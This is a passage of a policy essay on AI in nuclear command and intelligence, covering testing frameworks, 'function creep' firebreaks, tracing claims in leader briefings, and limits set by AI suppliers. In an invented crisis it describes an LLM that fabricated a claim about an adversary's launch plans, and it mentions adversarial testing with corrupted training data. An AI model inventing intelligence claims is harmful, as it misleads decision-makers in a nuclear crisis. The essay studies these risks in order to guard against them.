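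A label on each claim would be more useful. It could show whether a model wrote the claim and whether anyone had compared it with the original report. In the invented crisis, an adviser could then have seen that the phrase about preparations to disperse came from an LLM and that nobody had checked it.

An AI disclosure rule would not have saved the school at Minab, because people had created the outdated record. Readers also need to know how old a claim is and who last confirmed it, whether or not AI was involved.

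### Testing the tools, and where the tests stop

In its policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard framework for assessing the risks of AI in NC3 and warhead maintenance. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write it. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it.

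The framework would cover three hazards. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts, on data similar to what it would handle in service. They would watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. These tests would go beyond the aircraft-identification experiments, in which participants faced no penalty for a mistake. Testers would also attack the system with known methods, such as corrupted training data, to see how the model and its users responded.

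Tests like these would have had a good chance of showing that the LLM turned "six probable launchers" into a claim about B's plans. But the framework would not have applied to that LLM, because it was an ordinary intelligence tool outside NC3. Nor does the framework cover the Maven Smart System unless somebody connects it to nuclear planning. STRATCOM's officers know best how a crisis would unfold, but they also want these tools and might be reluctant to fail one. Independent testers with the power to delay a system would help.

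The memo also recommends that DARPA and the chief AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Pentagon and the Department of Energy coordinate decisions about the arsenal. Senior officials could then hear doubts about a model before they approve a new weapon or warning system that depends on it.

The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program already requires continuous checks on staff with nuclear duties, who can lose their certification for reasons including debt, heavy drinking, a personality disorder or misuse of computers. Lin suggests that AI could sort the large amount of information involved and flag cases for human review. Panda wants the programme to pay attention to AI because there are public reports of people whose behaviour changed after long exchanges with it. These suggestions would address the reliability of staff, but would not detect a warning model that had begun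 to make more mistakes after an update.

### A low-risk tool in the wrong hands

The data-combining system that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in September 2026 might not meet Lin's criteria for lower-risk AI. The unit wants results within seconds, but Lin favours tools whose output people have time to review. For example, he considers choosing targets in advance safer than choosing them in real time.

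Lin's criteria work less well for tools that frighten other states. Software that tracks an adversary's mobile launchers in peacetime could score well because commercial companies also track vehicles, analysts have time to check the results, each object either is a launcher or isn't, and the rest of the force can work without the software. But the adversary may conclude that its missiles are no longer safe and become more likely to launch on warning. Lin deals with that danger separately, under international agreements, which he thinks are unlikely to work. A state that used only his checklist could therefore approve the software without considering it.

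A tool that is safe in one use can also be put to a more dangerous one later. The Federation of American Scientists calls this "function creep" and proposes "firebreaks", which would prevent officials from using a support tool for more sensitive work without new tests, a new review and fresh authorisation. Maven shows why firebreaks might be needed, since it was first used to search drone video and later to rank targets. They would have forced officials to reconsider the tool before each new use, although officials who liked it might have approved them all.

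### Mapping what reaches the leader

Shanahan's proposal to map AI's influence through conventional as well as nuclear systems is the broadest and the hardest to carry out. The 250 systems in American NC3 alone form 31,125 possible pairs, and Shanahan acknowledges that no model or simulation can capture how all of them would behave in a crisis. He also wants exercises and wargames, but does not think they would be enough.

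Officials could make the task smaller by taking a leader's nuclear briefing from an exercise, tracing each claim to its origin and recording every program that had altered it. In the invented crisis, this would have revealed the vision model, the LLM and the allied report that repeated A's own flag. At Minab, a similar exercise might have shown that an analyst's corrections had no way to reach the target planners. Starting from a list of AI systems would have missed that problem, because such a list doesn't show missing connections.

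The map would go out of date whenever somebody updated a model or connected a new data source, so officials would have to redo it each time. They would also have to guard it closely, because it would show an intruder which programs can change a nuclear briefing.

### Can AI companies set the rules?

Participants in the roundtable thought that leading AI companies should adopt their own red lines against AI with nuclear launch authority. A supplier could put such a rule in its terms of use, but it would not affect summaries, image recognition or planning, which are what armed forces are buying.

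Broader terms can bring a company into conflict with its customer. On 27 February 2026 CNN reported that the Pentagon had set Anthropic a deadline in a dispute over the safeguards on its AI. The Federation of American Scientists, which cites the report, treats the dispute as a warning about what happens when industry and government are not aligned. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February, and Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to rank the targets. If so, the armed forces had built the model into their targeting system before the two sides agreed what limits should apply.

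A supplier's refusal would also have limited effect on a determined government, which could turn to another company or download an openly available model. On cyber tasks, openly available models were only months behind the leading restricted ones. Even a cooperative customer may run the software on a classified network where the company cannot see what people ask it. A request to summarise reports about an airfield may give the model no indication of whether the summary is for a logistics office or a nuclear briefing.

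Companies might achieve more through contract terms about information than by banning particular uses. A contract could require the supplier to tell the armed forces about known faults, warn them before an update changes the model's behaviour, and build software that keeps each claim attached to its source. The government would have little reason to resist these terms because it would benefit most from them, and they would be as useful in an ordinary intelligence office as in a nuclear command post.
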